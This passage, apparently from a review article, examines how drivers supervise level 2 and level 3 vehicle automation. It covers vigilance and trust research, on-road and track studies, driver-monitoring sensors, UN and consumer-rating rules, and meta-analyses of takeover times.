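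The false alarms matter to the interpretation. A tired driver might simply become more reluctant to respond, which would reduce hits and false alarms together. Signal detection theory separates reluctance from a real loss of discrimination with the index

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Take an invented driver who starts with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, a d′ of 2.9. If she only became more cautious about responding and her hits fell to 80%, her false alarms would fall to about 2% and d′ would stay the same. If hits fall to 80% while false alarms rise to 10%, d′ drops to 2.1, and she has become worse at seeing which events are dangerous. The pattern in the later experiment was of this second kind.

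Lee and colleagues criticise both experiments for measuring detection with a button or similar response rather than with braking or steering. Hazards also appeared far more often than they would on a motorway. A driver supervising a real system has even less to respond to, but also has scenery, conversation and the option of switching the system off.

### Complacency and misplaced trust

A complacent driver watches less because watching has rarely revealed a problem. This change in how the driver allocates attention doesn't require tiredness. It should build up over weeks of trouble-free driving and be present from the first minute of the next drive, whereas a decline in vigilance builds up within a drive and should ease after a break. Complacency can even seem sensible to the driver. Someone who has checked the car's steering on a thousand bends without finding a fault has some reason to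 check less often, at least until the steering first fails.

Misplaced trust is a false belief about what the system can do. It often leads to complacency, but either can occur without the other. A driver may know that the car ignores stopped vehicles and still glance at her phone, taking the chance that there won't be one. Another driver may watch the road constantly while wrongly believing that the car will stop for such vehicles.

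The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, surveyed users of three level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users (Automotive Fleet, *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters*, 2022). The differences between brands may come from the products, their advertising or the kind of person who buys them.

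High trust in driving automation is appropriate when it matches the system's capability. National surveys by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) show that US drivers have come to trust level 2 and similar technology more and to consider it safer, and the systems improved over the same years. Some drivers try to match their trust to what the system can do. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), people who supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving said they had learned how it tended to behave. One avoided city streets because the system made bad decisions there, and another used it only on a stretch of road that it handled well. Software updates could make part of this knowledge outdated by changing how the car behaved.

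Knowing where a system fails seems to help drivers supervise it. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise foreseeable failures, and compared these with unforeseeable ones, such as a mechanical fault. In the 30 seconds before a foreseeable failure, the drivers changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that this knowledge helps only with failures that give some visible clue in advance.

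### The meta-analysis and the lumberjack effect

If Bainbridge is right, people should cope worse with a failure when the failed system had been doing more of the work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments on process control, aviation and similar work.

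The meta-analysis ranked systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work within a stage, or if it takes over later stages. The stages run from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Within each experiment the researchers then computed Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

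Tau is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher outcome and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one. Suppose people recover best from a failure with low automation, next best with high and worst with medium. Recovery is better with more automation in one of the three pairs (medium and high) and worse in the other two, so tau is −0.33.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
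|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance when the automation failed got worse. The decline in awareness is less certain than the decline in failure performance. Five of the 11 experiments found that awareness declined, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Because tau uses only rankings, it doesn't measure the size of either decline.

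The researchers found the sharpest loss at the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They argue that people stay aware of the situation by choosing actions themselves, and that this awareness fades once the machine chooses. They identified the boundary by searching a small subset of the experiments after the data were in, so it is better treated as a strong hypothesis than as a measured threshold.

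In a car, a collision warning only gives the driver information. Adaptive cruise control also controls speed, deciding when to brake and then braking. A level 2 system controls steering as well, but still relies on the driver to recover from its mistakes.

### The objection from complex work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning deny that this trade-off extends to real workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had already questioned whether the available data suited decisions about complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, contrary to the prediction,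 and more automation did not impair their handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about extending results from simple tasks to complex ones.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The computerised procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, never failed. A valve in the plant failed, and a more capable assistant might well help a crew deal with that.
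- The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, not whether they knew the current values.
- The operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop" did follow the predicted pattern, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- There was no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare routine work with failures.

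The first objection matters most for driving. When a level 2 car doesn't brake for a stopped van, the automation itself has failed. The nuclear experiment tested something closer to a burst tyre in a car whose automation is working well, so it is a weak counterexample to the claim about supervisors of faulty automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that the original evidence is thin. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and Wickens and colleagues concede that few studies of real operators existed at the time and call the effect's application to real work an open question. Drivers don't clearly belong to either side of this dispute, since most are highly practised at driving but have no training in supervising. Direct tests in cars are more informative here than further argument about control rooms.

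### Eyes on the hazard, no action

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran such a test on a Swedish track. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automation. Each spent half an hour supervising a car that followed a lead car almost flawlessly, mostly at 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag, when the test car was about three seconds from it. By the formula above, a driver at 70 km/h had 3.0 − 1.2, or 1.8 seconds, to start braking hard, and somewhat longer to steer around the object.

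In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car stopped by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the car reached the object. The other 76 people received better instructions and reminders to pay attention, and the car did not brake.

| Instructions | Reminders | People | Hit the object |
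|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Half-hour training | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Half-hour training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All | | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The reminders kept people's eyes on the road, but the share of people who crashed did not differ significantly between conditions. Trained participants had been told explicitly that the system did not detect objects in the road. In the group given only the manual, all five people who hit the bag were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. Most of the nine who crashed in the third group also had their hands on the wheel.

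These drivers did not expect to have to act. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. Several told the interviewers that they had thought the car would handle it, or had realised too late that it would not. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced their expectations more than a lesson about the system's limits.

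This error is very hard to correct in time because a car that is about to brake late behaves just like one that is not going to brake, until the first one brakes. A driver who waits for proof that the car has failed to detect the object may get it only when there is no longer room to stop. Being ready to act therefore means having decided beforehand who will deal with an obstacle, and a camera pointed at the driver's eyes cannot observe that decision.

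Inattention still played some part. Of the 16 people who crashed after the half-hour training, 6 glanced away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Participants also rated their trust after the event, when they were looking for a way to explain what they had done.

The 28% collision rate is not an estimate of what happens on public roads. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, researchers sat in the car with them, and some said that hitting a bag or a balloon would probably have been harmless. Nobody drove the same scenario by hand, so some of the 21 who hit the object might have done so without automation too. The experiments do show that drivers who look attentive can fail as supervisors, so gaze alone is not a sufficient test of readiness.

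### Seeing as early but acting later

Lee and colleagues had 48 participants drive through a simulated town at 30 mph, manually and with a hands-off level 2 system, in daylight and after dark. Pedestrians walked out of side alleys, and oncoming cars turned across the driver's path. An eye tracker recorded when drivers first looked at each hazard, and the simulator recorded when they first braked or steered.

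Automation did not significantly affect how early drivers looked at the hazards that required action, but it greatly affected when they acted. The times below are measured from when the hazard materialised, so a negative number means that drivers acted in anticipation.

| Hazard | Manual | Hands-off level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
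| Oncoming car turning | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres in a second. Drivers were less likely to respond to a pedestrian who walked towards the road and stopped at the edge when they were supervising automation than when they were driving manually. They tended to wait to see whether the person would step out, whereas in manual driving they often eased off as a precaution.

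Overtrust cannot easily explain this delay, because the researchers had told everyone that the system would not respond to any hazard. Part of the delay may be physical, since drivers must move a foot to the pedal and their hands to the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite another recent experiment in which drivers reacted to silent failures faster with their hands on the wheel than with them off. Lifting a foot slightly is also an easy precaution in manual driving, whereas braking under level 2 switches the system off. The researchers had told participants to keep it on as much as possible, which must have encouraged some of them to hold back, so the delays may be longer than they would be among drivers without that instruction.

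### Behaviour on real roads

Most of the recent studies done outside the laboratory find that drivers give the road less attention when level 2 is on. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) analysed four sets of recordings from everyday driving. Drivers did non-driving tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when level 2 was active than when it was available but switched off. In older recordings that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute analysed, drivers who had used such systems before were almost twice as likely to do something distracting when the system was active.

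Change over time is the better evidence of complacency, and it varies between people. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a 2025 IIHS study, followed 29 people for four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist. In two groups of ten, drivers were more likely to be visually distracted or to take both hands off the wheel while using the system in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group, of nine, did both often from the start. A gradual rise would be expected if people learn from uneventful trips that watching is unnecessary. The third group must have had another reason, perhaps beliefs they already held.

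*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that drivers using hands-off level 2 automation spread their gaze more widely, look less at the centre of the road and look less often at places that matter for safety. A driver freed from steering could use a wider gaze to check side roads, so that change isn't necessarily worse, but looking less often at places that matter for safety is hard to defend.

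The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* provides some contrary evidence. Drivers responded more slowly to the detection task under level 2, and the foundation suggests that they may have been paying more attention to the road. But slow responses are ambiguous, and these came from the experimental part of the study, in which drivers knew that researchers were testing them.

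The everyday recordings have a different weakness, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to answer a message may switch it on first, so level 2 and phone use will appear together in the recordings even if the system did not cause the phone use. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) describes a project designed to check for this, which observed more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each. The distinction may not matter much for safety, since a driver who uses level 2 in order to text is still not supervising it.

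### Unannounced trouble on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following, excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The system was also more likely to disengage when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than it would have under a model of human braking, so drivers seem to notice when the automation brakes later than they would.

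Taking over did not immediately end the danger. Wang and Zhou measured time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the gap was still closing when the system disengaged, time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Where the driver braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

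Time-to-collision can fall even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed and the 25-metre gap to it is closing at 10 m/s, which gives a time-to-collision of 2.5 seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² is just enough to avoid contact, but time-to-collision starts to rise only once braking exceeds 10²/25, or 4 m/s². A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² will stop closing with about 8 metres to spare, but time-to-collision will still fall at first. It would dip in the same way in emergencies during manual driving, but Wang and Zhou have no such cases for comparison. The finding is still useful for judging interventions because it shows how much margin a driver needs when braking begins.

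A separate review of 749 safety-critical cases found that 43% involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late, or did not match what was recorded. The recordings cannot show which component was responsible, but these cases look very much like silent failures that a driver caught.

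The recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that either drove the car or logged the factory system. People who install it are probably more interested in automation than most car owners. The camera faced the road, so the recordings don't show where drivers were looking. The sample includes only takeovers, so a driver who never noticed the hazard would not appear in it.

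## Driver monitoring and alerts

Only the driver can catch a silent failure, so most level 2 cars check whether the driver seems to be supervising and issue a warning if not. No car on sale can determine what its driver is thinking (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, *Finding windows of opportunity*, 2024), so cars have to infer attention from what the driver's hands, head and eyes are doing.

### What each sensor detects

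The simplest method uses a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. It registers a hand only if the hand moves the wheel. A driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road can therefore get a warning despite following the manual, while a driver who steers with one hand and reads a phone in the other may get none. A capacitive sensor in the rim detects touch, so it avoids the false warning but still misses the driver reading a phone. Having hands on the wheel may speed up a response, but it is poor evidence of where the driver is looking.

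A camera facing the driver gives better evidence. Head pose, the direction the face points, shows when a driver has turned towards the back seat, but not when they lower only their eyes to a phone. Gaze tracking can detect lowered eyes, but it needs a clear view of them, which sunglasses or low sun may block. Mütze (2024) is the automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, he also questions how well these systems cope with the full range of drivers and lighting.

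The same camera can time eyelid closures. Closures longer and slower than a blink are a sign of drowsiness. This measure does not detect distraction in an alert driver, such as one watching a film, and a driver may have been drowsy for some time before the closures become obvious. The UN's vehicle-rules forum has adopted a separate regulation on fatigue warnings, according to *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) on the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

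None of these methods can reliably detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. Mental distraction tends to narrow the gaze towards the middle of the road ahead, so a preoccupied driver can score better on a crude eyes-on-road test than one who keeps checking the mirrors. A driver's false expectation is just as hard to detect. A gaze monitor would not have warned the drivers on the Swedish test track who were looking ahead when they hit the obstacle.

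### From the first reminder to a stop

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out a full sequence of warnings for level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems (DCAS). UNECE's rules on these systems matter in the EU, Russia and Japan but do not apply in the United States or Canada.

The original text requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The times in the table are for a driver who looks away at 110 km/h and never responds. They are the latest the regulation allows, and a manufacturer may warn sooner or skip a stage.

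| Time since looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask for eyes on the road, with a visual signal and normally a sound or vibration | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely, always with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately | 397 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop | 550 m |

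If the car then braked at a steady 2 m/s² (an assumed figure), it would take another 15 seconds and 233 metres to stop. The whole sequence would last about 33 seconds and cover nearly 800 metres.

Warnings about taking hands off the wheel follow a slower sequence. The first request comes after five seconds with no hand on the wheel, or after ten if the car can confirm that the driver is not looking away. A sound or vibration follows within ten seconds, and the car must begin to stop within ten more. Under the older UN Regulation 79, according to Mütze, a car could travel for a full minute with no hands on the wheel before the system switched off, and it did not have to monitor the driver's gaze.

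Mütze's main complaint is about the UN's five-second limit, which he wanted set at 3.5 seconds or, preferably, two. He cites 2006 research led by Klauer, in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's general rule on distraction warnings allows 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, with 1.5 more in exceptional cases. A shorter UN limit would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also warn more drivers who were about to look up anyway, and people tend to resent or ignore an alarm that is usually unnecessary.

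Drivers can also work around a time limit, even without meaning to. Under the regulation, a glance back at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count as renewed attention. If the time limit and this minimum were the only rules, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look at the road for 0.2 and repeat, watching the road for 4% of the drive without getting a warning. UNECE therefore requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road or warning the driver at once, but leaves the details to them.

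### How drivers adapt to reminders

Mueller and colleagues studied how reminders affect drivers over weeks, using recordings of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers with the torque sensor alone. Its first reminder was silent, with a grey icon, a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. If the driver still did nothing, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

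IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. In about half of the reminders, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough. Drivers typically responded within three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, and only 72 reminders escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

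Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers responded to alerts faster, but they also spent more time around each alert looking away and doing other things, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after it stopped. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned the alert sequence and found "windows of opportunity" within it. In the group's earlier survey, regular users of such systems said that reminders were only mildly annoying and that lockouts were far worse, which would explain why drivers tolerated reminders but avoided lockouts.

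The escalation figure comes from few events and few people. The study also had no group without reminders, so some of the growing inattention may be ordinary complacency that would have developed anyway, perhaps faster. The alerts clearly changed behaviour, but drivers became quicker at giving the wheel the slight turn the car required, not necessarily better at supervising. A camera-based reminder requires something closer to supervision, although drivers could presumably learn its timing too. Some drivers also deliberately get around monitoring of any kind.

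The Volvo trial in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* is a weaker test of better reminders. Its third group drove after Volvo had updated both the lane centring and the attention reminders. These drivers were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. The researchers recruited this group differently, choosing people who drove a lot on motorways, so it is impossible to tell whether the update helped.

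### From more looking to fewer crashes

Neither trial shows whether reminders prevent crashes. Shorter lapses sound safer, but there may be more of them. Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment, and the driver will avoid it only by looking up within s seconds. In a glance of L seconds away from the road, the dangerous part is the first L − s seconds, because a hazard that appears later will still be avoidable when the driver looks up. With n such glances a minute, the exposed time per minute is

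E = n(L − s)

If s is two seconds, one six-second glance a minute gives 1 × (6 − 2), or four seconds of exposure. Four three-second glances a minute give 4 × (3 − 2), also four seconds. In this hypothetical case, a reminder that halved the length of each glance would not reduce exposure, because the driver looked away four times as often. Glances shorter than s add no exposure in this model, which is roughly the reasoning behind a two-second limit. Even that limit is generous, because real drivers need extra time to understand what they see.

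IIHS describes the same uncertainty. Longer lapses increase the odds of a crash, but short ones can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good. The Swedish experiment was limited, but its results are discouraging because reminders directed people's eyes without clearly preventing collisions. Reminders still have some use, probably most for the longest lapses, because a driver who is asleep or reading for eight seconds has no chance of noticing a hazard.

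### The rules and ratings in 2026

UN Regulation 171 has changed quickly, mainly to let level 2 systems do more. MLIT's *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について* (2025), a briefing from Japan's transport ministry, summarises the first set of amendments, and the United Nations (2025) gives the date it became binding. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes the second set, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records its adoption in June 2026.

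| Version | Status | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | In force since 22 September 2024 | Monitoring of both hands and gaze; driver keeps hands on the wheel |
| 01 series | Binding since 26 September 2025 | Hands-off driving on motorways; lane changes that the car initiates on motorways, with hands on |
| 02 series | Adopted June 2026 | Manoeuvres that the car initiates, hands-off on motorways and hands-on on other roads, including in towns |

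The first amendments became binding six months after formal notice to governments. On the same timetable, the 02 series would take effect around the start of 2027.

The driver must still supervise the car during hands-off driving. While the driver watches the road, the car may omit requests to hold the wheel, except in certain conditions. If the driver ignores requests to look at the road, the car must stop.

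A further draft would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads. Under the proposed definition, according to GlobalAutoRegs, these roads must have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions and no junctions or marked crossings at road level, but they need not ban pedestrians or cyclists. Norway's expert asked what safety benefit the extension would bring. The working party amended the draft supplements in May and sent them forward for a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

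Consumer ratings also put pressure on manufacturers. Euro NCAP, which gives European cars their safety star ratings, introduced a new scheme in January 2026, and version 1.2 of its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) dates from July. According to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*, driver monitoring can now earn 25 points, while alerts for drowsiness and distraction used to earn two. The rest of the scoring changed too, so the figures are not directly comparable.

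Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the manufacturer submits a dossier and testers spot-check its claims. They also drive the car on public roads, and Euro NCAP may withhold the points if a feature has serious problems with driver acceptance. This seems sensible, because drivers have a reason to switch off a monitor that irritates them. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* protocol separately grades level 2 systems on both how well they assist the driver and how well they keep the driver engaged.

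The newest IIHS safeguard ratings in the United States, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings* (March 2024), covered 14 systems and rated none of them good. Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable, two systems marginal and 11 poor. The two marginal systems, General Motors' Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, scored above Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. To earn a good rating, a system must, among other things, monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position and use several types of escalating alert, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

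The ratings assess the design of the safeguards, not crash records, and software updates may since have changed some of the systems. The ratings also have a limited role in the institute's own awards. Under the criteria in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car can win the basic Top Safety Pick award on its crash tests, headlights and pedestrian detection, without any safeguard rating.

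### Can monitoring make supervision dependable?

UNECE accepts much of the case against the level 2 role. In the introduction to its regulation, it warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less closely, and concedes that monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. It responds by requiring better monitoring, clearer information and, as a last resort, a stop. Mueller and colleagues are also fairly optimistic about safeguards. They argue that because drivers learned Autopilot's rules so readily, they could learn safer habits from more robust rules.

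Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, thinks driver monitoring rests on a mistaken premise. Regulators tolerate gaps in what a level 2 system can handle because a human is supervising it. Humans are bad at prolonged supervision, so regulators add a camera to monitor the driver, but even a perfect gaze monitor could not tell whether the driver is concentrating. He also discusses a study that found Autopilot users reasonably vigilant, apparently because the system made mistakes often enough to keep them alert, but regulators could not require a system to make mistakes.

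He proposes banning hands-off driving and car-initiated comfort manoeuvres at level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe, and focusing on level 3 instead. But level 3 systems, which UN Regulation 157 covers, still depend on a person to take over. Some carmakers are also retreating from level 3, so for many drivers the practical alternative to a monitored level 2 system is driving by hand, which has its own distractions.

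Mütze is right that monitoring cannot establish that a driver is ready, but this does not show that monitored level 2 driving is more dangerous than manual driving. The risk also depends on how often the system makes a serious mistake, which gaze monitors do not measure.

In January 2026, before delegates extended the regulation again, China's representative asked the UN working party whether any evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative asked a similar question and worried that the new freedoms would bring level 2 too close to automated driving. The head of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation.

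Some data should come from the manufacturers. The 02 series requires reporting of safety-critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The original regulation defines such occurrences as collisions with the system switched on in which someone needs medical attention or a safety device such as an airbag deploys. Counts alone will not settle the argument, because calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven, and a fair comparison requires data from similar cars on similar roads without the system.

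## Taking back control after a request

The safety of level 3 depends partly on how quickly people respond to a takeover request and how well they drive afterwards.

### From the alert to a stable car

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) break the driver's response to a take-over request into stages in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The driver perceives the request, processes it, decides what to do, moves hands and feet to the controls, and acts. These stages can overlap. After acting, the driver still has to steady the car.

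| Time after request | What the user does |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | A chime sounds while she is typing a message |
| 0.5 s | She notices it |
| 0.9 s | She looks up at the road |
| 1.8 s | She has dropped the phone and has a hand on the wheel and a foot on the brake |
| 2.3 s | She brakes lightly, which ends the takeover time |
| 4.0 s | She realises that her lane is closed ahead and that a lorry is alongside |
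| 5.5 s | She starts to move over behind the lorry |
| 9.0 s | She is settled in the new lane at a steady speed |

After a takeover request, drivers can brake before they understand why they need to, because reaching for the controls is largely automatic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that the time people take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes from one scenario to another. Understanding the situation takes longer when it is more complex. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) similarly distinguishes between looking, understanding, intending to act and being able to control the car, which develop at different rates. The first control input is therefore an incomplete measure of readiness.

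Braking lightly before assessing the situation gains the driver time on an empty road, but swerving before checking the mirror can cause a crash that the original hazard would not have caused.

Researchers disagree about when a takeover has happened. Some stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first meaningful input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint prefer the second definition because they want to time conscious control. But sensors cannot distinguish a considered movement from a startled one, so some reflexes will still count as takeovers.

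A simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology suggests that the speed and quality of a takeover have partly different causes. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 people take over nine times each, with seven seconds before the car would reach a crash in its lane. They varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task, then used a machine-learning model to find what best predicted performance in the 466 usable takeovers.

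Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, especially in their reflexive responses. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far drivers felt their ability exceeded the demands of the task. This evidence is only suggestive, because each request came within a minute of the start of a drive, before boredom could set in. Drivers also rated their awareness and capacity afterwards, when they already knew how the takeover had gone.

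### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most of the studies dated from 2015 to 2018, and only five used a real car. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. In one of the quickest experiments, which averaged 0.87 seconds, the only task was to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

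The researchers analysed these times in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best evidence of cause because everything else stays the same. They then looked for correlations across all the studies, which uses more data but doesn't separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Finally, they fitted a regression model that combined both kinds of comparison to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant.

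| Change | Effect within experiments | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget or low urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Having to take account of traffic | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Audible alert | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibrating alert | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s | Not included |

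The within-experiment estimates for alerts and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. The two columns also make slightly different comparisons. For example, the within-experiment column compares a vibrating alert with a purely visual one, whereas the model column gives the effect of adding vibration to an alert that already makes a sound.

The model's effects start from a baseline of 2.15 seconds. This is for a level 3 user with a visual task but nothing in the hands, who hears an urgent request and has no traffic to consider. Because the model uses logarithms, its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the time by 1.26 and having to take account of traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so the estimate for a user with both is

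2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

The effect of a handheld device is partly physical, since the user has to put it down and move an arm back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a request might be urgent and suggest a mounted screen as a safer alternative.

Later work supports the concern about occupied hands. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024) combines 42 papers and classifies tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Tasks that were both visual and mental lengthened takeover time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more. In the 2019 data, however, manual activity such as tapping made no significant difference by itself. Both results could hold if busy hands delay takeover only when the eyes and mind are also busy, or when the driver has something to put down.

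Practice greatly improves takeover performance, so many published averages are better than a first-time user would achieve. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition. Regular users of a traffic-jam feature would also get practice, but mainly in routine handovers when the jam clears, not in emergencies.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time across six experiments that compared younger and older groups, some with average ages nearly 50 years apart. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may make up for it by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. In one experiment cited in Liang, Calvert and van Lint's review, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger ones took 3.61, while another experiment found no significant age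 difference.

The spread of takeover times increased with the mean (correlation 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to produce more very slow drivers. The true spread is probably wider than published, because studies generally leave people who never responded out of the average.

### Why more warning makes people slower

An experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), which Liang and colleagues include in their review, shows why warning people as late as possible is a bad idea, even though it would give the shortest takeover times. The car was travelling at 60 km/h. The last column is the first minus the second.

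| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

When people had seven seconds to take back control instead of three, they took 0.9 seconds longer to act but still had 3.1 seconds more afterwards to brake or change lanes. They may use the extra 0.9 seconds to check the mirrors or sit up properly. Zhang and colleagues borrow an explanation from research on braking in ordinary cars, which distinguishes how fast people can respond from how fast they are motivated to respond. When people have more time, they don't respond as fast as they can.

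Part of the relationship between time budget and takeover time may be an artefact. If a test gives drivers three seconds to take over, a driver who needs five crashes or drops out of the average, so the short budget appears to make drivers take over faster.

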